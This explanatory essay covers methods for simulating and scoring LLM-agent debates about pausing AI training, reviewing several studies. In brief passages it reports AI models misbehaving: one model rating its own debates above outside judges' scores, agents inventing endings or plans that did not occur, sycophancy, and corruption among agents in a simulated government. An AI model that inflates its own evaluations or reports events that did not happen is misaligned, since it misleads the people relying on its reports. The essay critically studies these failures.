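Economists may disagree because they put different numbers into the same calculation. Suppose a pause costs 1 per cent of one year's output and slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would end all future output. With constant output and a discount rate of *r* (the share of its value a benefit loses for each year of delay), all future output is worth 1/*r* years of today's output. At 2 per cent that is 50 years, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.01/50, or 0.02 percentage points. At 5 per cent it is 20 years, and the threshold rises to 0.05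 points. An economist who expects a reduction of 0.03 points would support the pause at the lower rate and oppose it at the higher one. Another who expects compute overhang to make the eventual restart more dangerous would oppose it at any discount rate. Economists may also disagree about growth and the value of lives beyond what they produce, which this calculation leaves out.

Economists can also disagree about who would write the rules. Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes regulation to keep out competitors. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, and that business loses power as an issue becomes politically prominent. An economist's role sheet should therefore state a discount rate, an estimate of the risk and a view on capture.

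The figures matter because a model that isn't given them will generate its own. In Zohny's first debate, the consequentialist, an agent instructed to maximise overall welfare, claimed that reassigning ventilators would save six to nine more people than leaving them in place. In the second debate, the same character estimated that a rule against reassignment would reduce the number of survivors by under 2 per cent, which would be about one person if it refers to the same 58 patients. Both the estimate and the vote changed between the debates, although the facts of the case did not.

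### Who gets a seat, and what it is worth

Zohny designed the two ventilator debates to test whether the choice of participants matters. Four characters sat on both panels. The first panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, and the second included a deontologist (who judges acts by duties rather than results) and a legal adviser. Both panels voted 4 to 2 for the same policy, which ranked patients by prognosis, broke ties with a weighted lottery and never took a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But only the disability-rights advocate was in the majority both times. The other three returning characters changed their votes, although the paper's abstract gives the number as four.

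Zohny attributes the shifts largely to the new members' arguments about duty, law and public trust. That is plausible, but each panel debated only once, and the software let the model's answers vary from run to run, so the nurse might have switched in a second debate with the original panel. Repeating each debate 50 times would separate the effect of the panel from chance.

Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, created 64 simulated residents and sent eight at a time to simulated public meetings about a bus route plan. Some groups were representative, and others favoured car owners, affluent older people or low-income passengers, for example. The residents criticised the plan and voted on it, and a planning agent revised it. Cho and Wu ran each kind of meeting with ten random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run.

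The choice of participants had no statistically significant effect on the average results. Representative meetings tended to produce smaller gaps between groups of passengers, but that could be chance. Holding a discussion had a much larger effect. On the smaller of two test networks, the plan chosen without discussion was the same for every set of participants. Discussion cut the cost of running the buses from 312 units to between 122 and 142, and the share of trips without a change of bus fell from 99 per cent to between 72 and 80.

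Cho and Wu conclude that the design of the process can matter more than who attends. The result may also have arisen because the simulated residents were too alike. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini generated all of their responses, and Cho and Wu cite earlier evidence that demographic instructions have weak or unstable effects on such agents. They present their system as a way to test sensitivity, not as a copy of real meetings. Bus routes also have physical limits that pull different groups towards similar plans, while people who disagree about a training pause may not even share an objective.

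The weight given to each group of stakeholders can change the result even if every vote stays the same. In Cho and Wu's meetings, a plan needed an average vote of at least 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it had to meet limits on service and fairness. Suppose a safety researcher gives a pause 0.9, a company 0.4, a policymaker 0.5 and an economist 0.4. The average is exactly 0.55, so the pause passes. If the designer adds a second company that also votes 0.4, the average falls to 0.52 and the pause fails.

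No choice of weights fixes this, because a pause would not be decided by averaging stakeholders' views. Companies have no vote on a statute, though they can sue or move abroad, and a panel's majority would not bind China. A better design separates the right to speak from the power to decide. Everybody with a distinct argument gets a seat, but the outcome depends on what those with legal powers do. If the goal is to surface arguments, the designer should deliberately include rare views, since one person can find a fatal flaw in a treaty. In an exercise meant to predict outcomes, however, giving every view a seat would exaggerate the influence of people whom governments ignore.

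### AI companies' models in a dispute about AI companies

OpenAI's o3 played all 12 parts in Zohny's debates. OpenAI had no obvious stake in ventilators, but it has a very large one in a pause on AI training. Using o3 to simulate a debate about such a pause would create a conflict of interest, because one party's product would write the speeches for that party, its competitors, its regulator and its critics.

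The bias need not be deliberate. A developer decides how its model answers questions about AI risk and about the company, and it has commercial and legal reasons to care about those answers. The model's training data may also include much of the company's publicity. But the direction of the bias is hard to predict. A model might favour its developer, or it might criticise the developer too readily because it was trained to appear impartial. It could also make every character lean towards moderate regulation, which would favour no company but would make both a total stop and no pause at all look like fringe positions.

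Before the debate starts, a researcher can check whether a model's own views are shaping the stakeholders it plays. The simplest check is to ask each model for its stance on the exact motion, first with no role and then as each stakeholder. If a simulated oil lobbyist and a simulated trade unionist both lean towards the view the model gave without a role, the role sheets are not overriding that view.

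A name swap tests for favouritism. The researcher gives two fictional companies identical records, calls one OpenAI and the other Anthropic, and counts how often the simulated regulator trusts each company's promise to stop training. The researcher then swaps the names and repeats the count. The test needs more than one model, because a preference for Anthropic might reflect something real in its public record. Suppose a regulator simulated with OpenAI's model trusts OpenAI in 60 per cent of runs and Anthropic in 55 per cent, while one simulated with Anthropic's model trusts OpenAI in 45 per cent and Anthropic in 65 per cent. OpenAI leads by 5 points with its own model and trails by 20 with Anthropic's. This 25-point difference suggests that the choice of model is affecting the verdict, though the two models' training data may also have included different news.

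Such tests need about 100 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points centred on 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 390. Replacing the real names with "Company A" and "Company B" throughout the debate takes less work and removes some of the bias, but the model can often still identify the company from a detailed sheet based on the company's record.

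### One model in every role

When one model plays every stakeholder, the characters are likely to share its factual mistakes, even if the model has no stake in the dispute. In a debate between people, a company engineer may correct a safety researcher who misunderstands chip inspections. But suppose one model plays everyone and believes that inspectors can reliably find any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The simulated company, inspector and minister may then argue fiercely about whether the limit is fair, without any of them pointing out that small clusters could escape detection. The debate looks thorough because the characters disagree about values, but none of them challenges the factual error they share.

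In Zohny's second debate, for example, the legal adviser asserted that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else, and Zohny thinks this probably influenced the nurse and the consequentialist. The claim may well be correct, but if it were wrong, the other five agents could have challenged it only with the same model's knowledge of English law.

If *n* agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, their average opinion is roughly as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, six agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent people, and a hundred to just under two. Adding agents or running the same model more times therefore helps very little.

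Mixing models from several developers should lower the correlation. With ρ at 0.2, six agents would be equivalent to three independent people. Mixing also exposes some errors, since a human can check any factual claim on which the models' answers differ. But developers train on much of the same public text, so the models will still share some mistakes. They will also all lack information such as what a minister heard in a classified briefing last week, unless the designer puts it into the prompt.

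If a simulation mixes models but each role keeps the same one throughout, a researcher can't tell whether a role prevailed because of its position or because its model argues better. At least one simulation of AI governance has this problem, because it assigns each company its own model. Rotating the models avoids it. With four models and four roles, four arrangements are enough for every model to play every role once. If a simulated company wins in all four, its position or role sheet is the more likely cause. If it wins only when the strongest model plays it, the result reflects the models' skill in argument. Rotation cannot expose a mistake that all four models share, so people who know about chips, treaties and competition law still have to check the facts the arguments depend on.

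## How a debate on a training pause is run and scored

Once the role sheets are ready, the designer must decide who speaks when, what the other agents see, what effects a decision has and when the run ends. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) offer a simple protocol for these choices in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They used it for debates on Korean environmental, family and nuclear policy, but it carries over easily to a training pause.

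### One run, step by step

A run starts with a motion that sets the terms of the pause. Its wording stays the same throughout the run so that early and late answers are about the same measure. The software then privately prompts each agent for its stance. Jang and colleagues presented two opposing positions in plain sentences and told each agent to choose the one closer to its view. They left out labels such as A and B and varied the order of the positions between agents, because both can sway a language model's answer.

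The agents then speak once each, in random order so that no role always frames the dispute or has the last word. The software gives each agent the transcript so far and prompts it for a view in two to four sentences. After each round, the software again prompts every agent for its private stance, this time with the transcript included.

The private answers never go into the transcript, because an agent shown its earlier position tends to stick to it. When nothing reminded agents of their starting side, 40 to 50 per cent of them changed sides over three rounds, depending on the model. Jang and colleagues then added one line to the first speaking prompt, telling each agent which side it supported, and the share fell to between 0 and 27 per cent. A designer could add such a line without considering that it makes agents less likely to change sides.

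A company might oppose a halt in public but be willing to accept one in private. The protocol in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) records both positions. At every turn, each agent gives a stance and a statement off the record, then another stance and statement in public. The agents do not know how many turns remain, so they cannot save a concession for the last one. The software also keeps the exact text of every request and reply, so critics can check what an agent had seen before it spoke.

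In a wargame the agents also make moves, and the game master works out the consequences and announces them before the next round. It helps to ask the agents for their stances after the speeches but before the announcement. Otherwise an agent may hear both a good argument and the news of a secret training run before it is next asked, and nobody can tell which changed its answer.

The software, not the agents, should decide when a debate ends. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated the jury from the film *12 Angry Men* and ended each run after three votes in a row without a change. Some agents, particularly those using Meta's Llama models, wrote an ending to the story even though the jurors had not reached a unanimous verdict. A simulated minister could likewise announce that a treaty had been signed when it had not. The outcome of a run therefore has to come from the recorded stances and moves,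 not the last speech.

### Snow Globe and Concordia

Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's system, has three kinds of agent. Players respond to the situation. A team collects its members' answers and has a leader combine them, so an AI company could be a chief executive, a lawyer and a head of safety who give one joint reply. The control, or game master, calls on the players, keeps the game's history and adjudicates. A person can replace any player or the control, using a web page that shows the prompt a model would have received.

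The control can also write the scenario, pick the players, introduce new developments and answer questions about the finished game. This saves work, but if one model does all of this, its mistakes can spread from the speeches to the scenario, the rulings and the summary. It is safer for a person to write the scenario and read at least some of the transcripts. Hogan and Brennen made sure Snow Globe could run on a gaming laptop with a small model, which matters to a ministry that cannot send its material to an outside company.

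In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, the game master has a more detailed job. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes the library's first version. Agents choose actions by answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in it. The game master keeps the state of the world consistent, tells each agent what it can observe, decides the effects of actions and resolves conflicts between them.

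The game master's most important duty is to track what the library calls grounded variables, such as money or votes, which the software stores outside the conversation. In a pause debate, these could be the number of chips in each data centre, the computation each company has used and the months left before the pause ends. If a company with 10,000 chips announces that it has moved 50,000 abroad, the game master can reject the move. Without grounded variables, the other agents would probably start arguing about the 50,000 chips.

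Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, rebuilt the library from interchangeable parts. An agent can now represent an organisation, with the organisation's accounts as one part. The game master can invent events freely, follow hard-coded limits or do something in between. Agents can act in turn, all at once or at any time. A pause debate needs at least the first two arrangements, because speakers should take turns but companies should choose secretly and simultaneously whether to keep training.

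People use the same library to test AI systems, create good stories and model society. These aims conflict in a pause debate. A game master written for drama will choose rulings that make the next round exciting, such as a leak on the eve of the vote, and a reader of the transcript may mistake that choice for evidence about real leaks.

### Who decides what a move causes

A language model can rule on moves the designer never thought of, such as the simulated company starting a forbidden training run at a data centre abroad. Snow Globe's control receives the players' plans with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". Adding "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to produce events that no player planned, such as a whistleblower or a protest. Hogan and Brennen consider adjudication perhaps the hardest task in automating open-ended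 games. When adjudication failed, the control usually repeated earlier text or made up plans that no player had proposed, and in a pause debate an invented concession could decide the outcome.

The model also samples its ruling, so the company might be caught in one run and escape in the next with no written reason for the difference. Designers can reduce this variation by giving the game master less to decide. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) used Concordia to simulate government institutions and study corruption among the agents running them. Their game master only reacted to what agents did and never introduced corruption itself. It also checked for consent, so that no agent could force another to act. In a debate on a training pause, the same check would prevent a simulated senator from ending the debate by declaring that the company has agreed to stop.

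Fixed rules are easier to inspect. If a rule gives inspectors a 30 per cent chance per round of finding a hidden training run, anyone who thinks that is too high can change it and run the game again. But rules cover only the moves their author foresaw. One compromise lets agents argue freely but choose their moves from a list, as they do in the version of Concordia described in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), where a separate component works out whether a move affects other agents. Another, used in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), accepts moves in free text but divides the game into scenes, each with its own place, characters and permitted events.

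The game master needs to calculate consequences that are quantities. Concordia allows this by letting part of the game master contain an existing financial or physical model. In an invented case, the leading developers own $60 billion worth of training chips, which lose a quarter of their value each year. If every chip sits idle during a six-month halt, the waste is 60 × 0.25 × 0.5, or $7.5 billion. If the developers can put 80 per cent of the chips to other work, the waste is $1.5 billion. The calculation leaves out lost revenue, the progress of foreign rivals and any benefit to safety, but critics can see these omissions. When the company and the economist disagree about how many chips would sit idle, the game master can recalculate.

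An "economist" agent without a quantitative model can only produce numbers that resemble the ones economists give. If it puts the cost of a halt at $40 billion, it may have recalled a published estimate, adapted one for a different policy or made the figure up, and the speech would read the same in each case. The agent's reasons may still be useful, such as the point that idle chips lose value, but its figures should stay out of the adjudication and any briefing until somebody has traced them to a source or a calculation. A quantitative model can also be wrong, and people may trust it too much because its results look precise.

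### A worked example

This example and its results are invented. The motion is that US law should ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months from 1 March, with inspectors checking the computing records of large data centres. The ban would then expire unless Congress renewed it. The players are the safety researcher, the AI company, the policymaker and the economist from the earlier role sheets, adapted to this motion. They debate for three rounds.

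Each agent ends its speech by choosing one move from a short list. The company, for instance, can wait or start its next training run early. If it starts early, inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding out, and any discovery becomes public before the next round. The software applies these rules without calling a language model. A debate counts as ending in support if at least three of the four agents favour the pause in the final poll. The researcher writes down this scoring rule before the first debate. The result measures the agents' opinions, not the chances of a bill passing in Congress.

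Four agents each speak once per round for three rounds, which makes 12 turns. The software also prompts each agent for its stance before the debate and after each round, adding 16 model calls for a total of 28. The researcher runs the debate 30 times on each of three models and adds two controls. In the first, a sealed monologue, agents see their own earlier speeches and the game master's announcements but not one another's speeches. The second leaves out the speeches and the game master and only repeats the stance question.

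| Condition | Speaking turns per run | Stance questions per run | Calls per run | Calls for 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 12 | 16 | 28 | 2,520 |
| Sealed monologue | 12 | 16 | 28 | 2,520 |
| Repeated questions only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1,440 |

The experiment takes 6,480 calls. A language model that adjudicated after every round would add three calls to each debate, or 270 in total. The control with repeated questions is useful because language models do not always give the same answer twice. When Jang and colleagues repeated their stance questions without any debate, between 5 and 30 per cent of answers changed, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness.

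### Reading the counts

On one of the three models, 18 of the 30 debates end in support, against 16 of the sealed monologues and 8 of the runs with repeated questions. With so few runs, each count needs an interval. For a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a model supports the pause in 18 of 30 debates, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of support runs from about 42 to 75 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with a model that supports the pause in most debates or in fewer than half.

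Speaking seems to make a difference, since support is 33 percentage points higher in the debates than in the runs with repeated questions (interval about 8 to 53 points). It is much less clear whether the agents influence one another. Support is only 7 points higher in the debates than in the sealed monologues, and the interval runs from 17 points lower to 30 points higher. Stances moved during the debates, but the monologues ended with similar support, so the thirty runs don't establish whether the agents persuaded one another.

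Suppose also that the company never offers to halt voluntarily in any of the 30 debates. The true rate of such offers could still be as high as about 10 per cent, since at that rate the chance of seeing none in 30 debates is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the aim is to surface arguments, this is a reason to run more debates, because the rare offer may be the one worth reading.

All these intervals describe what this model would do if the researcher kept running it with the same prompts. A thousand runs would narrow the interval to a few points but provide no more evidence about whether a real company would accept the halt. Similarly, 90 runs on three models are not 90 independent opinions. If the models end in support 18, 5 and 27 times out of 30, the combined figure of 56 per cent does not match the rate for any of them.

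Agents in the same run respond to the same speeches and events, so they are not independent observations either, and the right unit to count is the run. Thirty debates produce 120 final stances, and if 72 favour the halt, the share is again 60 per cent. Treating all 120 as independent would shrink the interval to between 51 and 68 per cent, and the researcher could announce a majority that the evidence does not support.

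Vedanta and Kumaraguru followed this rule in their study of corruption. They had a model score 28,112 segments of transcript but reported results by run, with only 8 to 12 runs in each condition. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the institutions of a stylised socialist state, none of the ten runs contained what they defined as core corruption. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of runs with core corruption extends to 31 per cent.

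### What should change the result and what should not

A researcher can test how fragile a result is by rerunning the debate with changes to its design, including some that should affect the result and some that should not. If the company's next training run is six months away instead of six weeks, a halt disrupts its plans less, so its support should rise. If the motion says "moratorium" instead of "halt", the result should stay the same. Reversing the motion is an even better test. If 18 of 30 runs support the halt and 20 of 30 also support letting training continue, the agents are mostly agreeing with whatever the motion proposes.

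Testing the effect of speaking order needs no extra runs. Thirty debates of three rounds contain 90 random orders, so each role opens about 22 rounds, and the researcher can check whether stances move towards whoever spoke first. Changing the model or rewriting the role sheets requires a new set of runs. It helps if a second person writes the new sheets from the same facts, because the first writer's phrasing may affect the results.

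Testing every combination of three wordings, two rules for speaking order, three models and two sets of role sheets would require 36 versions, and running 30 debates of each would take 30,240 model calls. Changing one feature at a time takes fewer calls but misses combined effects, such as a wording that affects only one model. A third approach is to draw the wording, order and role sheets at random for every run, so that the spread of results includes the effects of these choices. In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues similarly advised researchers to sample from many ways of asking a question. They added that no amount of such testing replaces a comparison with how people behave.

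Replaying a run exactly is a much weaker check. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five agents discuss three ways of financing health care for 20 rounds. The model always chose its highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so the researchers could reproduce a transcript exactly. They then slightly changed the model's internal state at a single token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two best candidates were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one candidate was far ahead.

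The researchers continued 15 of the altered debates to the end, and three reached a different final decision, which shows that one word can be enough to change a committee's verdict. They chose cases where the text had already changed, and their nudges were artificial and sometimes very large, so three in 15 is not the rate at which decisions change in general. Publishing a single reproducible debate on a pause shows that the software works, but the next debate might have reached the opposite decision.

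### Scoring what the agents say

Stance counts don't capture the arguments, which are the main product when the purpose of the debate is to surface them. Recording the arguments means reading hundreds of transcripts and noting, for example, which objections came up and whether the company answered them. Researchers often give this work to another language model, called a model judge, and check a sample of its results by hand.

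The model that wrote the speeches should not also judge them. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol scored the quality of reasoning in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while two judge models from Anthropic and Google gave the same debates an average of 1.95. Jang and colleagues therefore relied on the two outside models, and two of the researchers also scored 105 speeches. The table shows how closely the two researchers agreed with each other on those speeches, and how closely the two outside models did. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

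| Quality scored | Agreement between two people | Agreement between two model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Appeals to the common good | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Shows respect | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Responds to others | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that the model judges agreed closely about which speeches responded to others, but the human judges did not, so the models' agreement may reflect a tendency that they share and people lack. Hardly any of the judges agreed on the quality of reasoning, so a ranking of simulated stakeholders by how well they argued would mean little. Narrower questions are probably safer, because two people are more likely to agree on whether a speech mentions inspections than on whether it is well reasoned.

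High scores do not show that the agents listened to each other. Debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as lively ones on every measure except appeals to the common good.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru checked their judge more thoroughly. At least three people labelled each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing the judge's answers. When the judge reported corruption, a majority of the labellers agreed 82 per cent of the time, and the judge found 74 per cent of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their corruption rates are slightly too low, which is a sound inference for segments but not necessarily for runs, because one flagged segment was enough to count a whole run as corrupt. If all the segments came from the 180 runs in the main results, there were about 156 per run, and even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 79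 per cent of clean runs. The condition with no core corruption in ten runs suggests that the real rate was far lower, at least there. Scoring a long debate on a pause by whether an objection came up at all carries the same risk.

### Tracing a change of stance

If the company moves from opposing the halt to supporting it, readers can't tell why from the transcript. The safety researcher's evidence may have persuaded it, it may have drifted out of its role, or the longer prompt may have changed an answer that was already close. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates the stance outside the language model, which makes the reason for a change visible.

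After each message, a language model extracts the separate arguments and marks each as for or against the motion. A scoring model then rates each argument's strength from 0 to 1. When two arguments on the same side say nearly the same thing, only the stronger one counts, so repetition alone does not move the agent. The system then adds up the arguments that count:

*L* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(1 + *sᵢγᵢ*) and *S* = 2/(1 + e^(−*L*)) − 1.

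Here *p* is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and *s* is the argument's strength. The weight *γ* equals *a* (anchoring) for arguments an agent starts with and *u* (uptake) for those that come later. The stance *S* runs from −1 (complete opposition) to +1 (complete support). The language model receives *S* and writes a speech to match.

Suppose the company starts with two arguments against the halt, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and an anchoring of 0.8. Its stance is −0.42. It then hears two arguments in favour, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7. With an uptake of 0.4, its stance rises to −0.16, so it still opposes the halt. With an uptake of 1, its stance rises to +0.14, so it supports the halt. A reader can trace the change to the two new arguments, but the designer's choice of uptake decided which side the company ended on.

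Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stance follows a rule the researcher chose. Their system therefore cannot be used to find out how a company would react to evidence. To test how well the rule fits people, they replayed the arguments that 2,495 participants had received in online discussions, none of which was about a simulated pause, and compared the calculated final stances with the real ones. On the scale from −1 to +1, the typical error was 0.466, slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind, and 1,379 of the participants had not changed theirs. The improvement was much larger for people who had moved in the direction of the arguments, where the error fell from 0.718 to 0.395, but the researchers could identify those people only after seeing their final answers.

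The system has so far been tested only in discussions between two parties, and it keeps a single number for each agent. That number can't accurately represent a company that would accept a halt with inspections in China but reject one without them. A designer could calculate a separate stance for each term of the motion, but someone would then have to decide how to combine the stances into a yes or no. The company's lawyers might refuse the whole deal over one unacceptable term, while a formula that averages the terms would let four attractive ones outweigh it.

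## Simulated debates on AI governance so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a peer-reviewed simulation of a debate on pausing AI training. Researchers have instead had language-model agents draft rules for AI, play regulators and developers, and run AI companies in a simulated market. Each study includes some elements of a pause debate, but its designers partly determined the result in advance through the prompts, the payoffs or the rules of the simulated world.

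### Informal councils on slowing down

The closest thing to a simulated pause debate is an informal "council" of models on a public website. In *COUNCIL BRIEF — AGI Development Pace* (2026), Claude Code, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked whether humanity should pursue AGI as fast as possible or deliberately slow down. The brief told them to take a position they genuinely held and said that disagreement was the point. All three argued for slowing down, with stated confidence between 70 and 85 per cent.

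Without role sheets, a council of models mostly records their default opinions, which may depend on the question's wording. On *Should we pause the development of AI*, a page where the vendor Opper has models vote, Claude Opus 4.6 voted no, giving as one reason that "pause" is poorly defined.

In the council's session the next day, *AGI Development Pace + AI Consciousness (pipeline stress test)* (2026), an error message got into the brief, and three of the five agents answered a different question. One wrote an essay on why software limits the length of conversations. The council's chairman acknowledged the fault but still issued a synthesis, giving weight only to the on-topic answers. The website deserves credit for publishing the failure, but a simple check of the brief would have caught the error and stopped the session.

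### Letting people shape the agents

A council of this kind gives the people affected by a policy no say in what the agents argue. In *Governance in Silico*, by contrast, Reshef Kera, Navon and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot in which participants helped design agents to negotiate contested parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The researchers were mainly interested in the prompts, which they see as somewhere stakeholders can negotiate and represent their own agendas.

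*Governance in Silico* makes claims about the participants more than the agents. Reshef Kera and her co-authors argue that people gain political agency by directly controlling how an agent represents them, and that the approach improves public consultation. They present it as an alternative to the "frequently overstated promises of evidence-based policy". These claims could be true even if the agents negotiated badly. Testing them would mean comparing people who built agents with people who sent in ordinary consultation responses, to see which group understood the law better or influenced it more. For a pause debate, the pilot suggests that small developers or worried citizens could write their own role sheets, so the designer would rely less on stereotypes.

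ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) announces a 45-minute session at the 2026 WSIS Forum, a United Nations conference on the information society. In it, Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University present a sandbox that brings together players from government, industry, civil society, universities and the military. The sandbox is meant to test whether a policy or treaty clause still holds when adversaries attack it, coalitions break up or a sudden shock arrives.

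Players of Intelligence Rising had for years been making international agreements and struggling to keep them, so the announcement goes too far in claiming that no equivalent method exists for testing governance frameworks themselves. It also doesn't give the number of runs or any results.

Outsiders would struggle to check the method. Auracelle AI Governance Labs' *E-AGPO / E-AGSO-HT Suite* describes it as "open and auditable", but the company shares documentation only with verified partners who sign a non-disclosure agreement. In a related cyber game, Auracelle AI Governance Labs' *Auracelle Orion v4*, players choose among four governance options and try to score at least 0.50 on a composite index. Whoever sets the index's weights decides which policies count as good, so a government would need to see the weights to learn anything from a score.

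### Drafting rules by vote

In the first large experiment with agents making AI law, the agents had no stakeholder roles. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave ten open-source models four legal dilemmas, including a collision involving a self-driving car and a symphony created by AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earned 5 points each. They ran 24 games with all ten models and 40 in which five copies of one model debated each other.

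Some models won much more often than others. In the 120 rounds of the mixed games, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 times and Llama2 16 times, while Gemma3 and Llama3 won once each. Thirty rounds had no winner. Equally persuasive models would have won about nine rounds each, and chance alone would almost never produce differences this large. The agents had no roles, so the differences weren't due to the interests they represented. These differences are a good reason to rotate the models between roles in a pause debate.

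In the mixed games, most models voted for themselves in only 15 to 33 per cent of rounds, although doing so is usually the best way to collect points under the scoring rule. Even a deadlock gives far more points than a decided round if all ten agents collect 5 points each, since a decided round gives an average of 1 point per agent. The scoring incentive cannot explain the low rate of self-voting, so it must come from the models or from how they read the prompt.

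Other results follow from the design of the games. Hota and Jokinen compare the mixed games with the same-model games and conclude that diversity makes agents less insular, but the mixed games had ten players and the same-model games had five. One of their measures is edge density, the share of all possible links between voters that the votes make. They report 0.11 for the mixed games and 0.25 for the same-model games, and interpret the higher figure as denser support within the group. But each of *n* agents casts one vote, and there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, so the density is always 1/(*n* − 1), regardless of whom the agents vote for. This gives 1/9 for ten players and 1/4 for five.

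The win rates have a similar problem. Gemma3 won about 1 per cent of rounds in groups of different models and 19 per cent against copies of itself, which Hota and Jokinen describe as weaker agents gaining traction. But when all five players are Gemma3, a Gemma3 player wins every decided round, so the average win rate per player can reach 20 per cent without any player becoming more persuasive.

Group size does not fully explain the voting. Llama2 voted for itself 87 per cent of the time among its own copies, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random votes. Comparing five copies of one model with five different models would show how much of the change comes from model diversity.

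It is harder to tell what kind of law the agents made. Hota and Jokinen had Llama3 and Gemma3 label the main theme of each argument, and appeals to justice and legality were the most common. Both models had also been players, but people checked a tenth of the labels and mostly agreed with them. The researchers did not test whether the proposals differed in substance or only in phrasing. They claim only that language models could help human drafters by offering different perspectives and flagging possible biases.

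Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, looked more closely at the drafts. They ran 40 simulated assemblies to write a constitution for an imagined community of AI agents, a different setting from human stakeholders debating AI policy. In each assembly, one language model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a communitarian. Half of the design also included an adversary called the Hegemon. The assemblies produced 627 clauses in total, and all 40 assemblies prohibited "digital slavery".

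Beyond such common ground, the drafts depended strongly on the model. Z-AI's models devoted half of their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while GPT-OSS devoted 12 per cent, although both played the same cast of characters. Ricaud and Galushko also found that provisions about humans appeared only when the prompt called for them. Simulated debates meant to surface arguments could miss some for the same reason. If no simulated stakeholder mentions small developers in a debate about a pause, it may be because the prompt never mentioned them.

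The agents were better at adapting familiar law than at analyzing new issues. For example, they treated an AI's ability to modify itself as a form of human learning and did not examine it further. Ricaud and Galushko also report that characters sometimes lost their distinct identities or became sycophantic. They conclude that such assemblies can assist human lawmakers but still depend on human legal reasoning.

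### Regulation as a table of payoffs

Agents can also play AI regulation as a game with a few fixed moves. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, assigned three agents the roles of user, developer and regulator. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. The agents cannot communicate, and their prompt lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. All three agents ran on GPT-4o in some games and on Mistral Large in others.

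In one version, users can see the regulator's reputation, and they trust AI only if the regulator is strict. The table shows what each player receives in that version when unsafe AI harms users, where *b* is a reward for catching a developer who breaks the rules.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets if enforcement is cheap | Regulator gets if enforcement is costly |
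|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Complies | Lenient | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks rules | Strict | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + *b* | −1.5 + *b* |
| Breaks rules | Lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the user does not trust AI at all, the user gets nothing, a developer that complies loses 0.5, and a strict regulator loses the cost of enforcement.

When enforcement costs are low, these payoffs allow two stable outcomes, in which no player can gain by switching alone. In one, the user trusts, the developer complies and the regulator is strict. In the other, the user distrusts, the developer breaks the rules and the regulator does nothing. In single-round games, GPT-4o's agents tended towards the trusting outcome and Mistral Large's towards the distrustful one, a difference that came from the models, since the payoffs allowed both.

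When strict enforcement loses the regulator 1 point and leniency loses it nothing, the trusting outcome is no longer stable. GPT-4o's agents still tended to trust and comply. Buscemi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that the model mixes the payoffs with what it learned about real regulators and companies during training. A simpler possibility is that the model handled the arithmetic badly.

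When users could see the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and Mistral Large's became less trusting. A government using these games to decide whether to publish its regulator's record would therefore get different advice depending on which model it used. Repeating the game for ten rounds also changed the results. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's agents fell at first and then recovered.

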